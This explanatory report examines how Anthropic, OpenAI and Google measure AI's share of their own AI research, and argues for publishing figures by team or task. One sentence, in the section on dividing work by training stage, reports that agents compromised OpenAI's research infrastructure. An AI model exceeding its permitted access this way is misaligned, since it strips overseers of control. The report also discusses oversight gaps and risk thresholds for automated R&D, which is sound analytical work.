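# Measuring AI's share of AI research by team and type of work

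## AI's share of research work and the figures companies publish

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, now use those models for part of the work of building the next ones. This is usually called AI R&D automation. During 2026, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google all published figures for it, such as the percentage of code written by AI, the hours of machine work per hour of human work, or an engineer's output as a multiple of what it used to be. Each headline figure covers a whole company or research department, but the people in those departments do very different jobs, and AI may do almost all of the work in one job and very little in another.

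### How a frontier model is made

A workstream here is any kind of work that can be counted separately inside a developer, such as pretraining, post-training, infrastructure, evaluation or product code. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Pretraining staff choose the data, design the network, test designs at small scale and then monitor one very expensive training run. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers shape its skills and behaviour to make it a useful one, training it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Both stages depend on infrastructure, which consists of the chip clusters, software and tools used for training, experiments and serving (running the model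 for its users). Evaluation staff build and run tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Product code is the software that delivers the model to customers, such as a chat app or a billing system.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how the company's staff use AI, describes how the research streams fit together. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, write infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole process. The list does not include product code, which would be part of any count of all the code a company writes.

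### Share, uplift and acceleration

People who discuss these figures often confuse three quantities. AI share is the fraction of work attributed to AI systems, measured in units such as lines of code, tasks or hours. Uplift is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Acceleration is how much faster model capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period.

A high AI share can go with a low uplift. Suppose an engineer takes ten hours to change a training system, with two hours spent writing code and eight spent deciding what to change, waiting for test runs and checking results. If a coding agent then writes 90% of the lines and the writing takes twelve minutes, the AI share of the code is 90%, but the whole job still takes 8.2 hours. The uplift is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. If the engineer needs an extra hour to read the agent's code, the uplift drops to about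 1.1.

If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, the uplift is 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). This is Amdahl's law. If *f* is one fifth, the uplift can never exceed 1.25, however fast the agent is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports one case of this, in which human code review became a new bottleneck as staff pushed more code.

Line counts can also understate AI's contribution. In one incident from the same article, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours. The work would normally take two to three days, so Claude was roughly ten times faster, but the fix would add very little to a count of lines.

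Acceleration is an even less direct measure of AI's share of the work, because compute and human ideas also drive progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, found that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Claude's share of Anthropic's code at that time was in the low single digits, so capability growth can evidently speed up with very little AI labour. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, notes that acceleration is a lagging measure, visible only once a model has the new capabilities, and that crediting part of it to AI also requires estimating how much human research and training compute contributed.

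### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's June article reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025, when the coding agent Claude Code came out as a research preview, the figure was in the low single digits. According to a footnote, the figure is a share of lines merged to production. Anthropic considers it conservative because its system for attributing lines to Claude has gaps and because the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no human typed either. The company's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

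The more careful of the two figures probably leaves out a good deal of research code, because a script written for one experiment may never reach the production codebase. It also seems to include product code. Anthropic says an automated reviewer reads changes to the same codebase and, in a retrospective test, caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its consumer website. The article gives no breakdown by team or workstream.

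The second figure is that engineers now produce eight times as much code, and Anthropic gives two baselines for it. Near the top of the article, Anthropic says engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025". Further down, it says the typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024. These claims are hard to reconcile exactly. Output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025, so an average that includes 2025 should be higher than the 2024 level. If output in 2025 had been double the earlier rate, eight times the five-year average would be 9.6 times the 2024 figure. Perhaps "2021-2025" means up to the start of 2025, or the numbers are loosely rounded. The 2024 baseline is safer to quote because it is a single year before coding agents arrived.

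Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what the figure implies for uplift, though others at METR dispute his assumptions and conclusion. He reasons that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only so far. An engineer who used to spend half the day on code, and now spends no time on it, can at most double the time spent on other work, and so at most double the output. An eightfold rise would require that coding once took seven eighths of the day, which is true of few engineers. More likely, each finished piece of work now uses more code than before, AI has also sped up the rest of the job, or people are writing code they would once have skipped.

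There is direct evidence for the last of these. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a human four years, and presumably nobody would have spent that long on it. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made the general objection that the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how having AI changes which work a company does.

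The third figure is an estimate of uplift, and its wording addresses that complaint. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, as with no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The poll therefore covers only research staff and leaves out the extra clean-up work, but respondents had to guess how much they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) was more critical of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the survey gave little evidence on the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. The June article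 gives only the overall median from the March poll, with no separate results for pretraining, post-training or any other team.

Anthropic changed its approach in September, when its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research and development Claude performs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, with each task weighted by the human working time it takes. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a human supervised. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents dated July 2026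 and grouped them into a tree of 542 nodes. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

Anthropic used its own model to rate its own model, which is a reason for some doubt, but the index shows how much AI's share depends on the definition. According to these ratings, Claude ran none of the work with full autonomy in August, led 26% of it, and at least collaborated on more than 90%, and any of these figures could be called "AI's share". The 26% is also compatible with the 80% code figure from May. If an engineer directs every step of a task and Claude types every line, the task counts entirely for Claude in the code figure but not at all in the share that Claude led. Because the index is built up from small tasks, Anthropic could in principle split it by kind of work, which isn't possible with the line count as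 published.

### OpenAI's and Google's figures

OpenAI measures its agents' work by how long they run. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps. As of mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, total agent time had been below total human time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* gives the mid-August figure as 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, summed over agents that run in parallel, including those that other agents start.

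Converting this to a share gives about 76% of all hours worked (3.1 of every 4.1), but only if an hour of an agent's running time counts the same as an hour of a researcher's, which nothing in the data supports. Time an agent spends on a dead end also adds to the total. Over the six months before the September report, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours.

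The figure covers the research organisation but not product teams, so it is narrower than Anthropic's line count. OpenAI's appendix defines a "researcher" as any member of the research organisation, including some who build research infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the enterprise. The average therefore combines people who keep clusters running with people who invent training methods. The report does not break the 3.1 figure down by workstream, although it separately classifies the text agents produce by type of task. Its usage data cover most, but not all, agent use.

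OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), groups its measures into inputs (such as agent use), process and outputs (such as experiments and a capability index). The Rundown AI gives the October average as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. The earlier figure of 3.1 was per workday of labour, so the size of the rise is only approximate. The median researcher's daily use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. This fits the estimate by Epoch AI's Luke Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

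Agents' success rate without intervention also rose on delegated tasks that would take a human two to four hours, from 23% in March to 46% in October, though the mix of tasks changed over those months and researchers may simply have learned what to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that success rates ranged from 79% on checks of training runs to about 25% on complex inference code.

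The November report also has something close to an uplift figure, from a survey of 101 people. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If they would consider that an even trade, six people with agents are worth ten without, an uplift of about 1.7. This is well below the fourfold median at Anthropic, but the questions differ so much that the gap may be weak evidence of a difference between the two companies.

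*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. The figure dates from early 2026 and covers all of Google, where much of the programming is for search, advertising and phones. It does not separate out the code of Google DeepMind, the division that trains the Gemini models, so it is weak evidence of how much AI contributes to building them.

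### An outside estimate of acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures acceleration directly, which none of these company figures does. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying internal performance data, compute and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, a figure unrelated to the 80% of merged code.

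Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-defined tasks. Readers also cannot check much of the reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, figures from one company within a few months show an eightfold rise in code, a fourfold rise in self-reported output and a roughly twofold rise in the pace of improvement. This is about what one would expect if a bottleneck at each stage held back much of the gain from the stage before.

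### Why outsiders want the figures

Measures of AI's share of research work matter partly because developers have tied safety commitments to them. Anthropic's policy, for instance, includes an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. The reviewers could form this view only because they had seen private data, since the published share of merged code would not have settled the question.

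Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check results, or widen it by producing more code and experiments than people can review. To tell which is happening, an outsider would have to know where AI does the work and how often its errors get past review. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that hands more high-stakes decisions to AI while defects in AI-written work increase.

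The companies also present the figures as a warning. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Anthropic's Jack Clark said the aim was to "give people a sense of what's coming"; Clark expects progress to speed up in the coming years. OpenAI argues that the law should require it and its competitors to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself. Fortune (2026) reported the 3.1 figure alongside a warning about the pace from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. As a warning, a rough figure that a company calculates the same way and publishes every few months may be more useful than a precise one it publishes once. So far, though, Anthropic has changed its measure from lines of code to an index of tasks within a single summer.

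## What a company-wide average hides

The published figures combine teams that do very different work, and simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Whatever unit a company counts in, its overall AI share is a weighted average of the shares in its workstreams:

*A* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s*₁ is the AI share in the first workstream and *w*₁ is that workstream's weight, its fraction of everything counted. The weights add up to 1. They depend on the unit, so if a company counts merged lines, a team that merges twice as many lines as another gets twice the weight, whatever the code is for.

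### An invented company

Suppose a company merges a million lines of code in a quarter. All the numbers in this example are invented, and "training" covers both pretraining and post-training.

| Workstream | Merged lines | Weight by lines | Weight by staff hours | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product code | 600,000 | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| Infrastructure | 250,000 | 25% | 25% | 80% |
| Evaluation | 100,000 | 10% | 15% | 70% |
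| Training | 50,000 | 5% | 30% | 30% |

Weighted by lines, the average is 54 + 20 + 7 + 1.5 = 82.5%. Suppose AI's share of the training code jumps from 30% to 90% and nothing else changes. The people who build the next model now write 10% of their code themselves instead of 70%, which is probably the company's biggest change all year. The average rises by three points, to 85.5%. It would have risen by the same amount if AI's share of product code had gone from 90% to 95% instead.

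When the average is weighted by staff hours, the same event raises it by 18 points, from 66.5% to 84.5%, because training staff merge few lines but account for 30% of the hours.

A company-wide average reveals very little about a small workstream. If Claude writes exactly 80% of Anthropic's merged lines, any workstream with less than a fifth of the lines could contain no AI-written code. A low average can likewise hide a workstream that Claude leads entirely. In Anthropic's later task index, Claude is "leading" 26% of the work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), and it could lead every task in a workstream with a quarter of the weight without exceeding that total. Neither extreme is likely, but the published numbers don't exclude them.

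### When every part rises and the average falls

When the mix of work changes, the company-wide average can fall even if AI's share rises in every kind of work. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. In another invented case, a company merges 800,000 lines of product code, 90% of it written by AI, and 200,000 lines of training code, 30% of it written by AI. The average is 78%. A year later, the company has put far more effort into training and merges 500,000 lines of each. AI now writes 92% of the product code and 40% of the training code, but the average has fallen 12 points to 66%.

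The average falls because training code, where AI does less, grew from a fifth of the total to half. With the old mix, the higher AI shares would have raised the average to 81.6%, but the change in mix lowered it by 15.6 points, to 66%. If the two years came in the opposite order, the average would rise from 66% to 78% while AI's share fell in both kinds of work. A misleading rise like this may be the greater danger at a real company, because agents make routine product code quick and easy to produce, and a large increase in it would raise the average whatever happened to AI's share of training code.

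In OpenAI's data on computing power, a nearly unchanged total hid a large shift between models. In August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning work that the company analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

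### The argument for separate figures

The case for breaking the averages down has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI's share of the work differs between workstreams.
2. Workstreams differ in how much they affect the next model.
3. The weights in published averages follow the volume of work, not its effect on the next model.
4. So a published average can miss the change in AI's share that matters most.

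There is good evidence that AI's share differs by kind of task, but little evidence that it differs by team. The success rates of OpenAI's agents vary widely by kind of task, which fits the subtitle of its November report, *The jagged frontier*. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. Anthropic wrote in April that its acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". But none of this is broken down by team, and the real ranking of teams may not match the invented table. OpenAI says agent use has grown faster among its researchers than in its other teams, so its research staff may be ahead of its product staff.

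Workstreams clearly differ in their effect on the next model, at least in the extreme cases. A better training method goes straight into the next model, while a better billing page does nothing for it. Other cases are harder to judge. Claude Code is a product, but Anthropic's own researchers also use it, so improving it could speed up every other workstream. A workstream's effect also changes over time, because it depends on which step is holding up the rest. OpenAI expects that the tasks AI is worst at will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. If that is right, the workstream with the lowest AI share will often be the most important to watch, even though it may carry very little weight in a count of lines of code.

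Measures based on lines of code or agent running time weight each team's work by volume. Anthropic's task index, which is weighted by human working time, is a partial exception. If managers put people where they are most useful, an extra hour in one team should be worth about as much as an extra hour in another, so weights based on hours would reflect value to some extent. But managers also assign people to products to bring in revenue, which is a different kind of usefulness. Hours also leave out compute. A few researchers can settle the design of a training run in an afternoon and commit the company to months of spending on chips. Ideally a company would weight each workstream by its effect on the next model, but nobody knows those weights. Publishing a separate figure for each workstream would at least let readers apply their own.

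The conclusion follows, though it claims only that an average *can* miss an important change. The trend in a single figure can still be informative if the weights are stable. With fixed weights, the change in the average is the sum of each workstream's change multiplied by its weight, so a workstream with 5% of the lines can never contribute more than five percentage points. When Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code went from the low single digits to over 80%, small workstreams alone could not have been responsible, and the rise reflected a change in most of the company's code.

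The reply is weaker now than it was in 2025. A share above 80% can rise by less than 20 points, and a large change in a small workstream would move the average by only about as much as the gaps in Anthropic's system for attributing lines. The weights are probably not stable either. Kwa (2026) gives Anthropic's code output per person as 2.5 times the old baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Output more than tripled in two quarters, and product, infrastructure, evaluation and training code are unlikely to have all grown at the same rate.

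### Differences between people

An average over employees has similar problems. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. (Inference means running a trained model, valued here at customer prices.) That means that in every hundred researchers, the top ten together used at least $70,000 a day, while the bottom fifty together used roughly $30,000 at most. In November, Udinmwen reported use of up to $23,000 a day.

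OpenAI's average of 3.1 agent-workdays for the same month may therefore describe few of its researchers. The heaviest users could double their use and raise the total a great deal without changing the median. It would also help to know which teams they work on. If most were on one team, such as reinforcement learning, that would suggest agents had largely taken over that team's work. If they were spread across the organisation, personal habit would be a better explanation. Some of the gap must also come from differences between jobs, because OpenAI defines "researcher" broadly. Spending is also an input, so a person who uses twelve times as much inference as a colleague may not get twelve times as much done.

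Time savings vary widely too, even in a small group. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced software engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The time savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13. These factors cover only tasks for which people chose to use Claude Code, so they overstate the gain on the whole job.

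With a spread like that, the average depends heavily on how it is calculated. If two people each had ten hours of work, and one now works 1.5 times as fast and the other 13 times as fast, their mean speedup is 7.25. But their twenty hours of work now take 7.4 hours, so together they are only 2.7 times as fast. If they work in parallel on two halves of one project, it finishes only 1.5 times as fast, because it can't finish before the slower person does. A company whose staff report a large average speedup may therefore still finish projects only as fast as its slowest team allows.

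High averages also include people for whom AI already writes all their code. The Decoder quotes an Anthropic employee who had written no code personally for about five months. The AI share of such a person's code can't rise further, so any later gain has to show up in another measure.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the survey in its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

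The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at zero would both have had to choose it. Even if every employee had chosen that answer, their estimates could have been anywhere from 0% to just under 50%, a range far too wide to support a claim that a risk is very low.

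Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to the company, the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never answered the question directly. METR said in the original version of its review that this miscount was a significant issue, then removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR also thought that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the outcome, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

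The survey's framing may have pushed answers the same way. Its title named the safety level at stake, and staff read in the opening line that their answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out. The table with the central question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor issues. Its more serious concerns were the coarse answer options and whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work at all.

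In a May 2026 survey on AI use, METR (2026) found that its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup for how much AI had changed the value of their work. They may have had in mind a trial from early 2025, in which software developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. So the average in a survey like this depends on who is in the sample, as well as on what AI does for them.

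A sample of 16 is also too small to reveal differences between teams. If fifteen randomly chosen employees all give the same answer, up to about 18% of the staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. That 18% might include an entire pretraining team. Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff was eight times as large, and with five teams of equal size it would have had 26 people from each. That might be enough for a rough median per team, but it would not correct for people's tendency to overestimate.

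METR also objected to Anthropic's question of whether AI could take over a researcher's whole job. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, and people only chose the direction, the answer might well be no, but progress could still speed up enormously. This complicates the idea that one should watch the least automated workstream. A low AI share in one kind of work is weak reassurance when the rest has been automated, so a reader would need to see the shares side by side.

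METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk. It relied on evidence from outside the survey, mainly its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in a percentage. The pilot's terms allowed Anthropic to veto publication of the review, but it made no redactions. Opinion had shifted somewhat by the next model, Mythos Preview. Four of 18 respondents thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. METR considered this result useful but hard to turn into a measure of acceleration.

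### What eight times the code implies for research

The eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic led to a more technical dispute. Kwa asked how much more research each researcher must be producing if the figure is right. A strict bottleneck between coding and other work would hardly allow so large a rise, so Kwa's main model is a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

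*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1−β)

*Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, and *N* is the amount of everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. The exponent β is the fraction of working time spent on code before AI. If *C* grows by a factor of *M* and *N* stays the same, output grows by a factor of *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. The uplift depends heavily on β, ranging from 1.9 at β = 0.3 to 4.3 at β = 0.7.

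Cobb-Douglas also fixes how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. To relax this, Kwa moved to a more general function with one more parameter, the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is little use without more of the other. When σ is high they are like butter and margarine. Kwa assumed that researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, and calculated what would have to be true at each value of σ for code output to rise eightfold:

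| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes from the top row to the bottom. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so only a huge speedup could explain eight times the code. That speedup frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly the whole day on it, and a modest speedup is enough. The effects almost cancel because 8 happens to be close to *e*², about 7.4. For a much larger or smaller rise in code, the value of σ would matter more. Anthropic could rule out most of the rows by measuring how much of their time its researchers now spend coding (the third column).

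All of this treats code as uniform. When Kwa split it into low-stakes and high-stakes code and assumed that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less, the estimate fell. If coding time was divided evenly between the two before AI, the eightfold total implies a speedup of 22.6 on low-stakes code and only 2.8 on high-stakes code, which gives an uplift of 2.49. Across the splits Kwa thought plausible, the uplift ranged from 2.33 to 2.66.

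A split by team could lower it much further. Suppose that product engineers wrote half of Anthropic's old code and have since increased their output fourteenfold, while researchers wrote the other half and have doubled theirs. The company-wide rise would still be eightfold, but the formula would give an uplift of √2, or about 1.4, for the researchers. Kwa accepts in a footnote that research would have accelerated less if the gains were concentrated in jobs outside research. One commenter on the post suspected that most of the new code was for products such as Claude Code, which win customers but contribute little to research. Outsiders can't check this without a breakdown of the eightfold figure.

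Other replies questioned what a line of AI-written code is worth. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use it. Dividing the eightfold rise by a central value of 1.83, which Kwa calls "sketchy", reduces it to about 4.4, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than about a factor of two, because most of the growth came after AI was already writing the majority of the code.

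People also write things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times and the argument fails. Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6.

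A commenter also challenged the assumption that researchers divide their time well. Kwa assumes they do and infers that extra code must be fairly useful, but someone confident that extra code is of little use could infer instead that researchers are writing too much of it. Researchers have some reason to write too much, since coding with agents is fun and managers can easily see lines of code. An employer that publishes its line count probably adds to the temptation.

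After all the discounts, Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Any help with work other than coding would add to that. If AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. But the discounts that critics propose are plausible, and they could put the uplift anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.8. That range doesn't yet account for which teams the code came from.

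Kwa thinks an uplift above 2 is probably compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that its speedup from AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress. Uplift measures researchers' productivity, whereas progress also depends on compute, which AI assistance does not increase. Under a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the pace of progress grows with labour raised to the power 0.55 and compute raised to the power 0.45, so researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up progress by only about 1.8 times. Doubling the pace through labour alone would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa finds this more alarming than comforting, since on these assumptions Anthropic could automate more than 90% of its coding before reaching its own threshold of a doubling.

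Better data would settle some of the dispute and would be fairly easy to collect. One commenter suggested taking large samples of human-written and AI-written code, having AI delete every line it can without changing what the programs do, and comparing how much is left. The commenter wanted separate comparisons for production code and research code, because engineers may tidy up AI-written code for production but leave the code for a one-off experiment as it is.

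## Dividing the work by team, training stage, task or resource

A company that wants to publish separate figures must first choose how to divide the work. It can do so by team (who employs the person doing the work), by training stage (which part of building the model the work serves), by task (what the person or agent is doing) or by resource (whose computing power or tokens the work uses). Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and companies measure AI use by counting them. The same piece of work can be grouped quite differently under each scheme.

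### One stalled training run

In a hypothetical job that takes three hours, a researcher on the infrastructure team sees that a reinforcement-learning run stopped improving overnight and asks a coding agent to find out why. The agent reads logs for forty minutes and finds that the program that grades the model's answers has been timing out on long ones and scoring them zero, so the model has been learning to answer briefly. The agent writes a twelve-line fix. The researcher reads it, tries it on a small copy of the run, asks the colleague in charge of the run which saved version of the model to go back to, and restarts the run.

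If the work is divided by team, all three hours count as infrastructure. This is the easiest split to make, because a company already knows which team everyone is on. But someone on one team may be doing another team's work. Piskala (2026) drew on public job descriptions and hiring practices at leading labs to argue that research scientists, research engineers and machine learning engineers are now on a continuum and share most of their core skills. Job adverts are weak evidence of how people spend their days, but the design of Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* also suggests that roles overlap. It asks employees which team they are on and, separately, whether their role is all research, all engineering or something in between.

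OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports growth in output tokens by department. Among active users, the median researcher's output tokens were 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. The figure was 32 times higher in customer support, 27 times in engineering and 13 times in legal. These growth rates don't show which department used agents most, because a department that started near zero could grow fastest while still using very little. The paper also lists research as a single department, which probably covers several workstreams that outsiders would like to see separately, since OpenAI counts some infrastructure builders and project managers as researchers.

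When work is divided by training stage, the three hours count as post-training because the run was for post-training. A run's training stage is easy to identify but can mislead about the purpose of the work. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on and then restored it with heavy restrictions. From that day until 6 August, most of the company's reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models, measured by chip allocation, were meant to test the new safety and security measures. All of that computing power counts as reinforcement learning when classified by stage, though much of it went to security work.

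The job can be divided by task. The agent read the logs and wrote the fix, the researcher tested it, and two people decided where to restart. Only this division shows that AI did nearly all of one task and none of another. It also takes the most effort, because a person or a model has to decide which task each stretch of work belongs to.

If the job is divided by resource, it consists of the agent's tokens and the chip time used by the test and the run itself. Companies meter both closely, so these numbers should be accurate, but they have little to do with effort. If the run spent eight hours learning the wrong thing on 4,000 chips, it used 32,000 chip-hours while nobody was working, whereas the researcher's reading and the conversation about where to restart used no chip time.

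### Earlier lists of tasks

Economists usually study automation by task. Their standard source is O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the US economy and the tasks in each. A review published by O\*NET found that most of 19 major studies of AI's effect on work relied heavily on the database, and that they typically scored AI's effect on tasks, skills or job adverts and then added up the scores by occupation.

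O\*NET is too coarse for AI research. Its nearest entry, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", lists 15 tasks, the first of which is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. That task would cover the stalled run, but also almost everything else an AI engineer does.

In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen asked researchers what it would mean if AI systems could pass certain tests of research skill. Six predicted that such systems could automate a significant amount of AI R&D, and some people's descriptions of their jobs suggested that the systems could automate about half of their working hours. One warned that the effect could vary greatly by task, so the overall impact might be much larger or smaller than the share of hours implied. Five suggested measuring how much AI tools raise researchers'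 productivity, instead of testing agents that work alone.

### Epoch AI's taxonomy

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) lists more than sixty tasks at a frontier developer. It was motivated by a concern that forecasts of when AI will automate AI research tend to extend trends that are easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of task an agent can complete. But an agent that can fine-tune a small model may still be unable to coordinate five projects at once in a million lines of code. With a list of everything researchers do, a reader could see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers.

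The tasks fall into six categories, which follow the research cycle. The right-hand column applies them to the stalled run.

| Category | What it covers | In the stalled run |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing where to restart |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning the small test |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the fix |
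| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Noticing the stall, restarting |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Tracing short answers to the grader |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Talking to the colleague in charge |

Each category has its own inputs and outputs, and is divided into subcategories and then tasks. "Run", for example, has three subcategories: monitoring runs (watching them, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on course), keeping large clusters healthy and well used, and keeping the customer-facing service stable and fast. The definition of monitoring is broad enough that a classifier could reasonably put the whole three hours there, including the fix and the decision. Two people applying the taxonomy to the same transcript might therefore disagree, unless they first agree on how small a piece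 of work to label.

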